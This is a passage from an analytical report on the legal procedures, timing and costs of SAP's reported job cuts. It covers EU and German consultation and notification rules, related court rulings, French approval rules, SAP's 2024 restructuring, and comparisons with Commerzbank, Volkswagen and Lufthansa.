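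An employer "contemplating" dismissals on this scale must begin consultations "in good time with a view to reaching an agreement". The talks must cover ways to avoid or reduce the dismissals and to soften their effects, such as retraining. The employer does not have to reach an agreement, but merely explaining a finished plan does not count as consultation.

The employer must also tell the representatives in writing:

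- why it plans the dismissals;
- how many people it wants to dismiss, and in which job categories;
- how many people it normally employs, and in which categories;
- over what period the dismissals would happen;
- how it proposes to choose the people;
- how it would calculate any severance beyond what the law requires.

A worldwide total of 10,000 jobs would meet hardly any of these requirements. The works council in Walldorf would need to know how many developers or salespeople SAP wants to dismiss there, and by when.

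If SAP SE decides on cuts at SAP Deutschland or a Belgian subsidiary, the subsidiary still has to consult its own employee representatives. A subsidiary cannot excuse a failure to consult by saying that its parent made the decision and withheld the information.

### How definite a plan has to be

Until 2005, German employers could give notice first and consult afterwards, because the courts took "dismissal" to mean the day the job ended. If an engineer had a seven-month notice period, the employer had months to consult about a decision it had already acted on.

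The European Court of Justice ended this practice in Junk (C-188/03), a German case. It held that a dismissal happens when the employer declares that it is ending the contract, so the employer must consult before then. The court reasoned that consultation is supposed to prevent dismissals or reduce their number, which it can hardly do after the employer has decided (reproduced on legalguide.ie).

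After Junk settled when consultation must be over, a Finnish case, Akavan (C-44/08), dealt with when it must begin. In December 1999 the board of the computer maker Fujitsu Siemens supported a proposal to pull out of its plant at Kilo. Consultation followed, and the formal decision to end operations came in February 2000. The unions argued that the board had already decided in December, before consultation began.

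According to *Akavan Erityisalojen Keskusliitto AEK ry and ors v Fujitsu Siemens Computers Oy*, a summary by the British trade union law firm Thompsons, the court ruled that consultation must start once an employer has taken a strategic or commercial decision that compels it to contemplate or plan collective redundancies. The court did not want the duty to arise much earlier, because premature talks could limit a company's flexibility and worry staff about cuts that never happen. It also held that an employer need not have all the required information when talks begin and can supply the rest as they continue.

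Faegre Drinker's *'Contemplating' Collective Redundancies* (2009) explains that, in a group of companies, the subsidiary that employs the workers has the duty to consult. This duty arises only once the group has identified which subsidiary the cuts would affect.

Akavan did not settle exactly when the duty to consult arises, which matters at SAP. A British court later asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether it arises when an employer is only proposing a strategic decision that would foreseeably lead to redundancies, or once it has made that decision. The question appears in an opinion the Court published, but the Court never answered it because the case concerned a US army base, which the directive does not cover.

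In a February 2024 ruling about a hotel company in Mallorca (C-589/22), the court decided that the duty to consult arises when an employer, as part of a restructuring, contemplates or plans job reductions that may exceed the thresholds. The employer cannot wait until it is certain how many people it will have to dismiss. SAP therefore could not postpone consultation just because it hopes most people will leave voluntarily.

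### "In good time" under German law

Section 111 of the Works Constitution Act uses similar words, requiring the employer to inform the works council "in good time" and comprehensively about a planned operational change. German courts generally take this to mean after the employer has moved beyond loose ideas but before it has decided, while the works council can still influence whether and how the change happens. An executive can ask a colleague how the company might manage with fewer people without triggering the duty, but the company must inform the works council before the executive board approves a finished plan.

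Neither test gives an exact day, but the thresholds differ widely. In the earlier example of a workplace with 10,000 people, staff cuts alone count as an operational change once they reach 500 jobs. The EU procedure applies from 30 dismissals within 30 days.

Two other German duties can arise earlier. Section 92 requires an employer to inform the works council about staff planning, including future staffing needs and the measures that follow from them. In a company with more than 100 employees, the employer must also inform the economic committee, which the works council appoints, about planned reorganisations and new working methods. A works council that cannot yet prove SAP is planning dismissals could therefore still ask whether SAP's plans call for fewer staff.

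### Do the lists and quotas mean SAP must already consult?

The argument that SAP has a duty to consult rests mainly on the quotas that WirtschaftsWoche's insider described. A company that sets different quotas for different areas has presumably decided on a rough total to divide among them. The timing the insider gave would also fit a strategic decision in October or early November. In a workplace the size of Walldorf, a quota of even a few percent would easily cover more than 30 people.

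The opinion of the advocate general, who advised the court in the Finnish case, would also help the works council. According to Faegre Drinker's *Opinion of the Advocate General* (2009), the adviser thought the duty to consult would arise if the employer at least anticipated that redundancies might be possible, though not every measure likely to end in redundancies would trigger it. A company that asks every department where it could cut jobs seems to have anticipated that possibility.

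SAP can answer that it has decided nothing, as it told several newspapers. Executives often collect savings proposals and then reject many of them, and a quota may only be meant to make departments take the exercise seriously. Bloomberg's sources said the number was still open. Nobody has reported how many of the jobs are in Germany, so SAP could argue that it has not yet identified the companies and sites that would lose staff. It could also say that cutting a position does not always mean dismissing someone, and that it intends to make some of the cuts through transfers and retirements.

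If the quotas exist as described, the works council probably has the better argument. The Mallorca ruling does not require certainty about the number of dismissals, and employers rarely spread a 20% reduction across a department without expecting to lose people. If the lists are only a collection of ideas, SAP is right that the duty to consult has not arisen. The date when the executive board first approved a target would largely settle the question, but outsiders do not know it.

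SAP's accounts for 2026 may help show when it had a plan. Under international accounting rules, a company can normally set aside money for a restructuring only if it has a detailed formal plan and has either begun to carry it out or told the people affected. If SAP books a large restructuring cost for 2026, it would struggle to argue that it had no real plan before the new year.

SAP may also have begun informing some representatives. An employee representative knew about the January date, and might have heard it from management in the economic committee or on the supervisory board. Informing a few people in confidence would make it harder to accuse SAP of complete secrecy, but it is not the same as consulting the works council in writing.

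### The notification to the employment agency

Sections 17 and 18 of the Protection Against Dismissal Act put the directive into German law. Besides consulting the works council, the employer has to notify the Federal Employment Agency before it gives notice to the employees. The thresholds apply to each workplace and to any period of 30 calendar days:

| Employees in the workplace | Dismissals that require a notification |
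|---|---|
| 21 to 59 | More than 5 |
| 60 to 499 | 10% of the staff, or more than 25 people |
| 500 or more | At least 30 |

In theory, SAP could dismiss 29 people every 30 days at a large site without notifying anyone. That is about 350 a year, which might be enough for a small programme but not for one that removes a tenth of the staff.

A programme with no compulsory redundancies can still require the full procedure, because voluntary exits count if SAP prompts them. FGvW, a German law firm, lists termination agreements and early retirement schemes among the exits that can count as dismissals. The relevant date is the day the employee signs, not the last day of work. If 30 employees in Walldorf accept a severance offer in the same month, SAP may need to have notified the agency before the first of them signs.

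The order of the steps is strict:

1. SAP gives the works council the required information in writing and consults it.
2. The consultation ends, with or without an agreement.
3. SAP notifies the agency and encloses the works council's comments. If the council has not commented, SAP must show that it informed the council at least two weeks earlier and explain how far the talks have got.
4. SAP gives notice to the employees.
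5. The dismissals can take effect one month after the agency received the notification. The agency can shorten this waiting period or extend it to two months.

SAP can combine the consultation with the talks on the reconciliation of interests, as long as it makes clear to the works council that it is doing both. If the talks fail, it can end the consultation once it has negotiated seriously and sees no prospect of agreement. It should record the date the consultation ends, because the later steps depend on it.

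The agency uses the waiting period to look for ways to help the employees, such as finding them other jobs. It does not decide whether the dismissals are justified.

### When a mistake makes dismissals void

For years, German courts treated most dismissals as void if the employer got the notification wrong. In December 2023 the Sixth Senate of the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) proposed to abandon this penalty, which it considered disproportionate. Before deciding, the court asked the European Court of Justice what the directive required. The answers, given on 30 October 2025, disappointed many employers.

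In *Case C-134/24 Tomann* (2025), an insolvency administrator had dismissed a trading company's employee without notifying the agency. The Federal Labour Court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether an employer could send the notification later and have the dismissal take effect 30 days after that. The Court of Justice ruled that it could not. It reasoned that if employers could dismiss employees first and notify the agency afterwards, the procedure would lose its purpose, which is to make consultation and notification come before dismissals.

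In the second case, Sewel (C-402/24), the employer's notification lacked information, but the agency acknowledged receipt and did not object. According to the judgment, as reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, the agency's silence does not make a defective notification valid. The 30 days start only when the employer has submitted a proper one. SAP therefore could not rely on an official's confirmation that its forms had arrived.

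The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) applied both rulings on 1 April 2026. *6 AZR 157/22* (2026) confirmed that a dismissal without a required notification does not end the employment. *6 AZR 152/22* (2026) concerned a flight captain at an insolvent airline with about 348 staff. The airline began consulting the pilots' representatives on 15 June 2020. The administrator notified the agency on 1 July, but the consultation ended only in mid-July, with a reconciliation of interests. Although the captain received notice on 29 July, after the consultation had ended, the dismissal was void because the notification had come about two weeks too soon.

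That ruling is a warning for SAP, because the administrator had waited to reach an agreement with the representatives before giving notice. The court did not examine whether there were good operational reasons for the dismissal. The case had taken more than five and a half years to decide.

The court has been more lenient about small errors. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, reports that on 25 June 2026 the court upheld a dismissal although the notification had announced 34 dismissals and the employer made only 31 or 32. GvW (2026), another law firm, welcomes the greater certainty but warns that a missing or premature notification can still invalidate every dismissal. It will probably remain unclear for some time which other errors do so. SAP could rely on the June ruling if it planned 500 dismissals and reported 520, but it might not be able to if it left out a whole job category.

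At the start of the consultation, the employer must also send the agency a copy of the information it gives the works council. In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that this duty does not protect individual employees, according to Agence Europe's *Obligation to provide prior information on proposed collective redundancies*. Failing to send the copy is therefore less risky for SAP, because an employee is unlikely to win a case over it.

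If a dismissal is void, the job continues and SAP owes the salary from the end of the notice period, minus what the employee earned elsewhere. Suppose 300 people on €7,500 a month sue and win a year after their notice periods ended. SAP would owe up to €27 million in back pay. It could dismiss them again, but if the number of dismissals still exceeded the threshold, it would first have to repeat the consultation and the notification. Employees who did not sue in time would normally get nothing.

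### Compensation under section 113

A dismissal can be valid under this procedure and still come too early under the rules on operational changes. The attempt at a reconciliation of interests requires a conciliation board, but the EU consultation does not. If SAP consulted properly, notified the agency and then gave employees notice before the board had finished, the dismissals could be valid, but the employees could claim compensation under section 113 of the Works Constitution Act.

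A court sets the amount, usually up to 12 months' pay. The limit is 15 months for employees aged at least 50 with 15 years' service, and 18 months for those aged at least 55 with 20 years' service. Employees can also claim for other financial losses, such as lower pay after a transfer, for up to 12 months.

Severance under a social plan counts towards the compensation, which reduces the extra amount SAP would owe for acting too early. If the Walldorf engineer with 22 years' service is 48, the maximum compensation would be €90,000. A social plan with a factor of 0.5 already pays €82,500, so the penalty would be at most €7,500.

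The penalty matters more if no conciliation board can impose a social plan, as with the 600 job cuts in the earlier example. Those employees earn €7,500 a month and have 12 years' service. The maximum compensation for all of them would be €54 million. On a more cautious assumption of half a month's pay per year of service, they would get €27 million. A full six months of negotiation would cost SAP about €45 million in salaries and other staff expenses. An employer that looked only at these figures might decide to pay the compensation rather than spend the time negotiating.

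SAP has other reasons not to do that. It needs the works council's cooperation on transfers, AI tools and any list of names, and the council would probably not help if SAP had just ignored its rights. SAP could also be fined for informing the council late or incompletely, but the maximum of €10,000 is too small to deter a company of its size.

### Can the works council get an injunction?

Since compensation may not deter an employer, works councils sometimes ask a labour court for an injunction against dismissals until the negotiations are over. Germany's regional labour courts disagree on whether the law allows this. Courts in Hamm, Hamburg and Munich have allowed such injunctions, reasoning that a right to negotiate has little effect if the employer can carry out its plan in the meantime. Courts in Düsseldorf and Cologne have refused them. In their view, parliament chose compensation as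 the penalty, and a works council that cannot veto a restructuring should not be able to stop it through the courts.

The regional labour court for Baden-Württemberg, where SAP has its headquarters, also decided against such an injunction in October 2009. Another chamber could rule differently today, particularly because the European Court of Justice has become stricter about consultation, but the works council could not count on that.

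The Federal Labour Court has never resolved the disagreement because urgent proceedings of this kind end at the regional courts. SAP's employee representatives also could not easily choose a friendlier court. If the company works council negotiates for all German sites, the case belongs to the labour court for SAP's headquarters. A local council in Hamburg or Munich might have better prospects, but only for matters that can be settled at its own site.

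An injunction would at most buy time. It would lapse when the negotiations ended, and SAP could then go ahead.

### What the SE works council can demand

The SE works council's rights depend on SAP's agreement of March 2014, so the statutory rules are only a guide. Those rules apply where a company and its employees have not agreed otherwise, and they treat mass dismissals as exceptional circumstances. Under these rules, management must inform the council in good time, provide the necessary documents, and meet it on request. If management then decides not to follow the council's opinion, the council can demand a second meeting to seek an agreement.

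The SE works council cannot require SAP to change the plan. Its main advantage is that it can compare what SAP says in different countries. Representatives in Walldorf may see only the German figures, but colleagues from Prague or Paris can share what they have been told. If SAP justifies the cuts in every country by saying another site is cheaper, the council might be the first to notice.

The fine for failing to inform it is also small, at up to €20,000 under the German law on SE companies. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* (2025) addresses the same weakness at European works councils, which represent staff in multinationals with a different legal form. It entitles these councils to give an opinion and receive a reasoned written reply before management decides. Member states must introduce dissuasive financial penalties that take a company's annual turnover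 into account or have a similar effect.

This reform does not directly help SAP's employees. It amends only the directive on European works councils, and SEs such as SAP normally fall under a separate 2001 directive. It would also come too late for cuts in 2027, because member states have until 1 January 2028 to pass laws implementing it, and most of the new rules will apply only from 2 January 2029. SAP's SE works council could ask to add the same rights to its own agreement, but SAP would not have to accept.

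### France requires official approval

French law goes further than German law because a company needs a public authority's approval for its job protection plan (plan de sauvegarde de l'emploi). A company with at least 50 employees must draw up this plan if it wants to dismiss at least 10 of them within 30 days. The plan describes internal transfers, retraining and help with finding work elsewhere.

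The employer consults the elected staff committee, which has two months to give its opinion if there are fewer than 100 dismissals, three months for 100 to 249, and four months for 250 or more. A negative opinion does not stop the plan. The regional labour authority then has 15 days to examine the plan if unions representing a majority of the staff have agreed to it, or 21 days if the employer wrote it alone. If the employer wrote it alone, the authority also checks whether the measures are adequate for the means of the company and its group, so a profitable group like SAP would have trouble defending a meagre plan.

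If the authority does not reply in time, the plan counts as approved. But dismissals without approval are void.

Suppose SAP wanted to dismiss 120 people in France and first met the staff committee on 8 February 2027. The committee's three months would end on 8 May. If SAP submitted its own plan that day, the authority would have until 29 May, and the first letters could go out on 31 May. The French timetable is more predictable than the German one, where much depends on how long the conciliation board takes. But a German employer doesn't need an official to agree that it has offered its staff enough.

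### From a January announcement to the first exits

This calendar for Germany assumes that SAP announces its plan on 28 January 2027 and informs the works council in writing the same day. The exact date is invented. The calendar also assumes that no agreement bans the dismissals, that SAP makes no mistakes and that the statutory notice periods apply. In the first version, the two sides agree after about three months. In the second, conciliation board talks end without a deal after six months.

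| Step | Agreement after three months | No agreement after six months |
|---|---|---|
| SAP announces the plan and starts to consult | 28 January 2027 | 28 January 2027 |
| The talks end | 30 April | 28 July |
| SAP notifies the agency and begins the hearings on individual dismissals | 3 May | 29 July |
| The works council's week to respond ends | 10 May | 5 August |
| Employees receive notice | 11 May | 6 August |
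| The one-month waiting period ends | 3 June | 29 August |
| Exit with less than two years' service | 15 June | 15 September |
| Exit with 12 years' service | 31 October | 31 January 2028 |
| Exit with 20 years' service or more | 31 December | 31 March 2028 |

The June date would apply to few people, because SAP has hired little since July 2026. Most employees' notice periods would outlast the agency's waiting period even if it were extended to two months, so an extension would mainly delay the exit of the newest staff.

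Volunteers could leave sooner. If SAP and the works council agreed on a severance programme by 12 March and SAP notified the agency on 15 March, employees could sign from the next day and leave from the middle of April. SAP could offer such a programme first and postpone the harder talks about dismissals until it knew how many people had accepted.

SAP could bring the later dates forward by starting to consult in December, before the announcement. Each week of serious talks before 28 January could save about a week later. SAP would have to show the works council a plan that was still open to change, and would risk details reaching the press before the annual results.

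Which of the two versions happens would also affect the savings investors expect. JPMorgan's analyst assumed the cuts would probably have their full effect from 2028. An agreement in April would take even the longest-serving employees off the payroll by then, but without one SAP would still be paying them for the first three months of that year.

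## What earlier job cuts at SAP and other German companies show

In 2024, bargaining at SAP changed how people left and probably how much the job cuts cost, but did not reduce the number of cuts. More people left SAP in Germany than the company had planned, because so many wanted the terms on offer. Commerzbank and Volkswagen also agreed to very large cuts on condition that people left voluntarily.

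Works councils may still influence the number of job cuts. A company that expects long negotiations may plan fewer cuts from the start, and outsiders see only the figure it announces.

### Fifteen years of job cuts and growth

SAP cut jobs at least five times between 2009 and 2023. The 2009 round was its first since 1988, and Eurofound's *SAP, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2009) puts it at 3,300 jobs worldwide, about 6% of the workforce. SAP wanted to make the cuts through ordinary departures and termination agreements but did not rule out dismissals. It cited the economic crisis, although its 2008 profits had beaten analysts' expectations.

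In later rounds of cuts, SAP also promised new jobs. In 2015 it cut about 2,250 jobs, 3% of its staff, while creating a similar number in growing parts of the company, according to Fortune's *SAP to cut 2,250 jobs worldwide as it refocuses on Cloud* (2015). It had cut a similar share the year before. In 2019 it cut about 4,400 jobs, mainly through early retirement, and planned to recruit about 8,000 people. The chief executive at the time said this was not a cost-cutting move, Eurofound reports. SAP cut another 3,000 jobs in 2023.

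SAP's workforce roughly doubled over those years, from 51,800 to more than 107,000, so its job cuts have mostly replaced one group of employees with another. SAP has had a works council in Germany since 2006, so these rounds can't be compared with one that took place without a works council.

### How the 2024 target grew

In January 2024, SAP announced a restructuring that would affect about 8,000 positions. It expected to cover most of them through voluntary exits and retraining. It estimated the cost at around €2 billion and planned to end the year with about as many employees as before. Its shares rose 7% on the news (Mitchell, 2024, *Staff Reps Slam SAP's Restructure*).

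According to Eurofound's *SAP, Internal restructuring in World* (2024), SAP's plan covered about 2,600 positions in Germany, out of 4,100 in Europe. By early April, SAP and the employee representatives had apparently agreed on the terms for German staff.

Employees could apply for a voluntary programme with severance pay or, if they were over 55, for early retirement. There would be no compulsory redundancies. SAP and the works council agreed on criteria for accepting applications, but SAP kept the right to turn people down, for example to avoid losing critical know-how.

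Around 5,300 people in Germany had applied by the end-of-May deadline, heise online reported, citing Handelsblatt. SAP would not confirm the number. Handelsblatt also heard from management circles that there was "some scope for deeper cuts". In July SAP raised the worldwide target to between 9,000 and 10,000 positions, which Klein attributed to "a higher acceptance rate in our voluntary program", according to Aussiedlerbote's *SAP is cutting more jobs than planned*.

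| | Plan in early 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Positions affected worldwide | About 8,000 | 9,000 to 10,000 (raised target) |
| Departures in Germany | About 2,600 | 3,479 |
| Cost | About €2 billion | About €3.2 billion |
| Full-time equivalents at the end of 2024 | Similar to 107,602 | 109,121 |

Departures in Germany exceeded the plan by 34%. The works council presumably wanted generous terms, and these let SAP cut more jobs than it had first proposed. The council could reasonably answer that nobody had to leave, and that it had no reason to keep people who preferred to take the money and go. The number of cuts is therefore a poor measure of how well a council has bargained.

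### Who got an offer

Eurofound describes the German programme as aimed at people over 55, but the applications only partly fit that description. According to heise online's *More people want to leave SAP than severance payments are planned*, which also relies on Handelsblatt, about 3,200 came from employees old enough for early retirement. Another 2,100, many more than in earlier rounds, came from people who wanted severance pay. SAP reportedly told a staff meeting that it would approve 99% of the early retirement applications and apparently only about half of the others.

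The final figures are lower for both groups. Eurofound's *SAP, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2024) cites news reports that nearly 2,800 people retired early and just over 600 left with severance. About 87% of the older applicants therefore left, but only about 30% of those who had applied for severance. Around 1,800 people told SAP they wanted to leave but did not go under the programme. Some may have decided to stay after seeing their offer, but many were probably younger staff whose skills SAP wanted to keep.

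The programme was voluntary for SAP as well as for its employees. The selection criteria might have protected applicants from a manager's personal preferences, but they gave nobody a right to severance.

The share of SAP's German workforce that left through the programme is less certain, but it was at least 13% if heise online is right that the 5,300 applicants made up more than 20% of that workforce. That would put the workforce at no more than about 26,500. Eurofound's workforce figure of just over 15,500 would raise the share to 22%, but that figure is almost certainly too low, because 16,500 people answered a staff survey in Germany the same summer.

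### Why headcount hardly moved

SAP's headcount fell only briefly before new hires made up for the departures. At the end of June 2024 the company had 105,315 full-time equivalents, almost 3,000 fewer than three months earlier. Most of that drop must have happened outside Germany, since the German applicants were not due to hear about their applications until 17 June. Six months later the total had risen to 109,121.

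The gender groups on SAP's *Social Performance* page for 2024 add up to 109,973 people, which is higher than the number of full-time equivalents because some people work part-time. The 2025 page gives 111,397 people, or 110,650 full-time equivalents. SAP thus kept its January 2024 promise of a similar headcount, even after the last employees who had volunteered to leave were gone.

Acquisitions account for part of the growth in headcount. They brought in 912 of the 1,519 full-time equivalents added in 2024, so SAP added about 600 without them. In 2025 they brought in 375 of 1,529.

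The mix of jobs changed more than the total. During 2024, sales and marketing shrank by 745 full-time equivalents, while research and development grew by 1,146. Administration also grew, by 267, even though the programme was supposed to make the company more efficient. If SAP now cuts product development, it would be shrinking a function it was still expanding two years ago, and it might find it harder than it did then to offer displaced developers another post.

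### The cost per position

SAP booked €3,144 million in restructuring expenses for 2024, compared with €215 million the year before, according to its *Financial Performance* page. SAP's *Quarterly Statement Q4 2025* (2026) puts the final cost of the programme at about €3.2 billion. The €3.1 billion often quoted in the press covers only the first year. SAP paid out €2.5 billion of this final cost in 2024 and €0.8 billion in 2025.

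Dividing €3.2 billion by the number of positions gives:

- €320,000 per position, if the programme affected 10,000;
- about €356,000, if it affected 9,000.

The January plan came to €250,000 per position. At that rate, 2,000 extra positions would have added €0.5 billion, but the cost rose by €1.2 billion, so the other €0.7 billion must come from a higher cost per position. One likely reason is that the people who accepted were older and had served longer than SAP had assumed. The terms agreed with employee representatives may also have been better than SAP had budgeted for. SAP has not published a breakdown separating the two.

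The result is not an average severance payment, because some of the positions belonged to people who retrained and stayed. Dina writes that the programme removed about 10,000 roles, but SAP calls them affected positions. If 2,000 of the 10,000 people stayed and their retraining cost little, SAP would have spent up to €400,000 on each person who left. The average also mixes countries with very different pay and severance rules, and it leaves out recruitment and the time new employees need to learn the job.

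SAP also had a smaller "2025 workforce transformation", which cost about €0.2 billion. It did not include this cost in the 2024 programme or exclude it from adjusted profit, although it had excluded the earlier restructuring costs. The company can evidently keep reducing or replacing staff after a programme has officially ended, with much less publicity.

If 10,000 new job cuts cost €320,000 each, SAP would again spend €3.2 billion, about a third of its operating profit for 2025. JPMorgan's analyst expected the cuts to add €750 million a year to profit after reinvestment, so SAP would need a little over four years to recover the money. That could give SAP a reason to offer less this time. Employee representatives could point out that in January 2026 SAP announced a plan to buy back up to €10 billion of its shares, roughly three times what the 2024 programme cost.

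A repeat might also attract fewer volunteers. Nearly 2,800 of the employees most interested in early retirement have already left, although others have turned 55 since. German companies had a record 149,000 vacancies for IT specialists at the end of 2023, so many people who took severance in 2024 could expect to find work quickly. A developer who believes AI is reducing demand for programmers everywhere would probably want more money before giving up a permanent job. But some of the 1,800 applicants who stayed in 2024 may still want to leave.

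### What staff objected to

In April 2024 SAP's European works council criticised the restructuring in an internal email that reached Handelsblatt, accusing management of making decisions "solely or primarily based on costs", without regard for what employees, teams and locations were worth to customers. According to Mitchell, the council also complained that SAP had not justified the business case or said precisely which inefficiencies it wanted to remove.

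These complaints are about whether the cuts made sense, which was for SAP to decide. SAP raised its target for job cuts after the email. The council may have won some changes in private, but those changes did not lower the total number of cuts.

A June 2024 staff survey suggests that the works council was not alone. Only 38% of German employees had "full trust" in the executive board, down from 50% the previous October, according to a Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral. Just 15% of employees said that reorganisations had improved their working conditions in the previous twelve months, and 51% of the German workforce would have taken a similarly paid job at a competitor.

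SAP instead emphasised that 70% still approved of its strategy, down only two points. Both results can be true, since someone might well agree that SAP should put AI into its products and still not trust its leaders to treat staff decently in the process.

Besides the job cuts, employees complained about pay rounds that did not keep up with inflation and a new rule that required them to be in the office three days a week. Some had worked mostly from home for years before the pandemic. The survey cannot show how much of the lost trust was due to the restructuring.

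SAP's own measure of employee engagement shows a similar drop across the company, from 80% in 2023 to 74% in 2024, before a recovery to 76% in 2025, according to SAP's *Financial Data*. SAP had expected a drop. Börsen-Zeitung's *A conversation with SAP-CFO Dominik Asam* reports that it lowered its 2024 target from 76–80% to 70–74%. The index also counts towards the executive board's annual bonuses, so board members have a small financial interest in how staff feel about the cuts they decide on. Lowering the target presumably reduced the drop's effect on those bonuses.

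### Commerzbank, Volkswagen and Lufthansa

Commerzbank's job cuts are the closest in size to SAP's reported plan. In February 2021 the bank decided to cut about 10,000 full-time posts by the end of 2024, which meant roughly one in three of its jobs in Germany, and to close hundreds of branches. It reached a framework agreement with its works council in May. The Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the trade unions, presents this as a case of cutting 10,000 posts without dismissals. The foundation has an interest in showing that codetermination works, but its account also shows that the employee side did not get the number of cuts reduced by much.

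Commerzbank expected the restructuring to cost about €1.8 billion, or €180,000 per post, little more than half of the figure for SAP. The comparison is rough, because Commerzbank's total included the cost of closing branches and SAP's covered employees in many countries. Commerzbank was also in a much weaker financial position, and a works council can ask for more from a company with record profits, though SAP's higher salaries alone would explain part of the gap.

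At Volkswagen, employees could threaten to strike. In September 2024 the carmaker cancelled an agreement that had protected its German staff from dismissal for three decades. It also demanded a 10% pay cut and would not rule out closing plants. Around 100,000 employees joined short warning strikes in December. On 20 December Volkswagen and IG Metall agreed to cut more than 35,000 jobs in Germany by 2030 without compulsory redundancies, and the company gave a new guarantee against dismissals until the end of 2030. It dropped the idea of immediate plant closures, though car production in Dresden was to stop.

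The employees paid for much of this themselves by giving up pay rises and part of their bonuses. Volkswagen expected to save €1.5 billion a year in labour costs. A union can make that kind of exchange because it negotiates wages, but SAP's works council has much less to offer.

In a more recent case, Lufthansa announced in September 2025 that it would cut 4,000 administrative jobs by 2030, most of them in Germany. It attributed the cuts to digitalisation, the growing use of AI, and closer cooperation between its airlines, which removes duplicate work. It said it would consult its employee representatives. Because the programme runs for another four years, it shows more about how a German company explains such cuts than about how they end.

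| | SAP, 2024 | Commerzbank, 2021 | Volkswagen, 2024 | Lufthansa, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number announced | 8,000 | 10,000 | No official figure before the talks | 4,000 |
| Number after talks | 9,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 | More than 35,000 | Programme still running |
| Compulsory redundancies | None in Germany | None, according to the Hans Böckler Foundation | Excluded until the end of 2030 | Programme still running |
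| Time to agreement | About ten weeks | About three months | About three months | – |
| Cost to the company | €3.2 billion | About €1.8 billion | Partly offset by lower pay | – |

None of the three completed negotiations visibly reduced the number of jobs to be cut. Volkswagen's came closest to doing so, because closing plants would probably have eliminated more jobs, and sooner. All three companies did agree to avoid compulsory redundancies. The agreements took only two or three months, so bargaining did not delay the cuts for long.

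These well-known cases may be misleading, though, because newspapers and foundations write about large companies that reach an agreement. A works council that quietly talks its employer out of 50 job cuts does not make the news, and neither does a company that drops a plan because it expects trouble.

### What economists have found

Statistical studies avoid this problem by comparing thousands of workplaces, but workplaces with works councils differ from those without. German employees choose whether to elect a council, and councils are common in large, old industrial workplaces and rare in small, young ones. Suppose the older workplaces would lose 1% of their jobs each year with or without a council, while the younger ones would add 3%. A simple comparison would then show a gap of four percentage points between workplaces with and without councils, even if the councils had no effect on jobs.

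*Works Councils and Separations* (2010), by Boris Hirsch, Thorsten Schank and Claus Schnabel, combined data on German workplaces with their employees' job histories to compare employees of similar age, pay and qualifications. Where there was a works council, fewer people moved to another employer, and fewer left for unemployment or other forms of non-employment. The second result is more relevant to SAP, because people who are dismissed often have no new job to go to. But the data did not directly record who had been dismissed, and well-run firms might both keep their staff and have works councils.

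Fewer departures do not necessarily mean more jobs, because a firm that finds it hard to dismiss people may also hire fewer. John Addison and Paulino Teixeira found in *The Effect of Works Councils on Employment Change* (2006) that German workplaces with a works council had slower employment growth. Staff often set up a council when they fear for their jobs, however, so the trouble may precede the council. Uwe Jirjahn's *Works Councils and Employment Growth in German Establishments* (2010) allowed for this and found a positive effect on employment growth. His method depends on assumptions about why some workplaces have councils and others do not, so it does not settle the matter, but it shows that the negative result is fragile.

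*Voice at Work* (2021), a study of Finnish firms by Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer, has a stronger design. It compares firms above and below the size at which the law gave employees new rights to representation, before and after each change in the law. This largely removes the problem that employees choose whether to have representatives. A 1991 law on representation in company management did not affect how many people left voluntarily and improved job security slightly at most. A 2008 reform of workplace representation had similarly limited effects.

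Finnish employee representatives have weaker rights than a German works council, and the 2008 reform applied to firms with only 20 to 29 employees. The effect at SAP could therefore be larger. Most German workplaces of SAP's size have a works council, so researchers have almost no similar companies without one to compare with SAP.

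## Would protection in Germany move the cuts abroad?

Protecting jobs in Germany could move some of the reported cuts abroad, but probably fewer than one for every German job saved. Most of the cuts would fall outside Germany anyway, because roughly three quarters of SAP's employees work elsewhere. In its 2024 round of cuts, SAP ruled out compulsory redundancies in Germany, but Germany still seems to have taken more than its share of the cuts.

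### What the reports claim

Deutscher mentions the guarantee that Bloomberg reported, then infers that the layoffs may mainly affect employees in other markets. According to Cornelißen's summary, an insider told WirtschaftsWoche that the more people in Germany volunteer to leave, the fewer will have to go in the United States.

Deutscher expects few exits in Germany and the insider allows for many, but both assume that SAP has a fixed worldwide target. Only a fixed target would force SAP to cut a job elsewhere for every job it keeps in one country. The target may not be fixed, since trend.at reports that the talks could still change it. No report breaks the 10,000 down by country.

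The insider's claim could still be true within a single department. Suppose a department has 40 people in Walldorf and 60 in the United States, and its manager has a quota of 20 cuts. If eight people in Walldorf accept an offer, the manager has to cut 12 jobs in the United States, but if 15 accept, only five. This can happen if the two groups do similar work and the manager may fill the quota in either country.

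The claim is also convenient for SAP, since an employee in Walldorf who is hesitating over a severance offer might be more willing to accept it if they think it will save a colleague's job. That is a reason to want better evidence than one unnamed source, though the claim may still be true.

### Where SAP's employees work

SAP publishes staff figures for three regions, not for individual countries. The table combines SAP's full-time equivalents by function with earlier totals from its *Social Data*.

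| End of 2025 | Europe, Middle East and Africa | Americas | Asia-Pacific and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 50,837 | 27,760 | 32,053 |
| Research and development | 18,589 | 5,845 | 13,531 |
| Sales and marketing | 12,031 | 9,829 | 4,963 |
| Change in all staff since the end of 2023 | +1,646 | −755 | +2,156 |

Germany is SAP's largest base. Judging by the 2024 severance applications, at most about 26,500 people work there, or 24% of SAP's total staff, and the true figure is probably not much lower. That is far short of the majority Dina claimed.

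Bloomberg's sources expect the cuts mainly in product development and sales. Only 15% of SAP's developers work in the Americas, compared with 36% in Asia, so if SAP spared developers in Germany and cut the same kind of job elsewhere, it would have to cut more in Asia than in the United States. The insider's scenario of cutting jobs in the United States instead of Germany is more plausible for sales, where the Americas have 37% of the staff.

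### Dividing 10,000 cuts

The calculation below assumes exactly 10,000 cuts and 26,500 employees in Germany, which leaves about 84,000 elsewhere.

| Exits in Germany | Cuts elsewhere | Share of staff outside Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400, in proportion to its staff | 7,600 | 9.0% |
| 3,500, as in the last round | 6,500 | 7.7% |
| None | 10,000 | 11.9% |

Most of the cuts fall abroad in every row. Deutscher's inference would therefore prove correct even if employees in Germany had no special protection, so it is weak evidence of any guarantee's effect.

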